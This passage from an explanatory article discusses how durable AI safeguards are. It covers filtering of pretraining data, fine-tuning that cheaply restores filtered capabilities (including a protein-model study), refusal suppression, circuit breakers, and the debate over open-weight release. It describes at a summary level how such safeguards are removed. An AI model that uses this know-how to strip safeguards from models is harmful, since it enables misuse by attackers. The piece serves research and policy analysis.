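Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is inexpensive. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing, assuming the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues had acknowledged that extra steps are cheap, and expected obtaining the text to be the obstacle. The biology, chemistry and cybersecurity test material they drew on had cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous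 material might be harder to collect.

Maiwald and colleagues tested a case in which data is easier to get. They left viral proteins out of the training data for protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, made clearly worse predictions about mutations in viral proteins, but its predictions for other proteins didn't change. Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80. The cost rose with model size, so filtering may protect larger models for longer, but $80 would deter hardly anyone with the data and skills.

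### The dispute over open-weight release

Supporters of open release can argue that much of the research on refusal depended on it. Independent researchers found the refusal direction, measured the side effects of suppressing it and exposed the weaknesses of circuit breakers because they could download models that few of them could have afforded to train. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims and keep a few companies from controlling the technology.

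Opponents reply that developers can't recall released weights, so a weakness discovered later stays in every existing copy. Because open models trail the best closed ones by only months, dangerous abilities that appear in closed models may soon be available without monitoring.

Filtering offers a partial compromise, since a developer could release a model that lacks the most dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues did something similar when they published their models but not the text they had removed. But someone has to decide what counts as dangerous. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same filters can suppress any information a government or company dislikes, and that filtering public datasets can affect other developers' models without those developers knowing. With removable modules, someone similarly has to decide who gets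 the full version of the model.

The two sides disagree partly about values, such as how much weight to give concentrated power. They also disagree about how much a particular model would help someone do harm, which developers can measure before release. Hossain and colleagues criticize the common practice of testing a model only with its safeguards intact. For an open-weight release, it is more relevant to test a version without refusal, because others will be able to make one.
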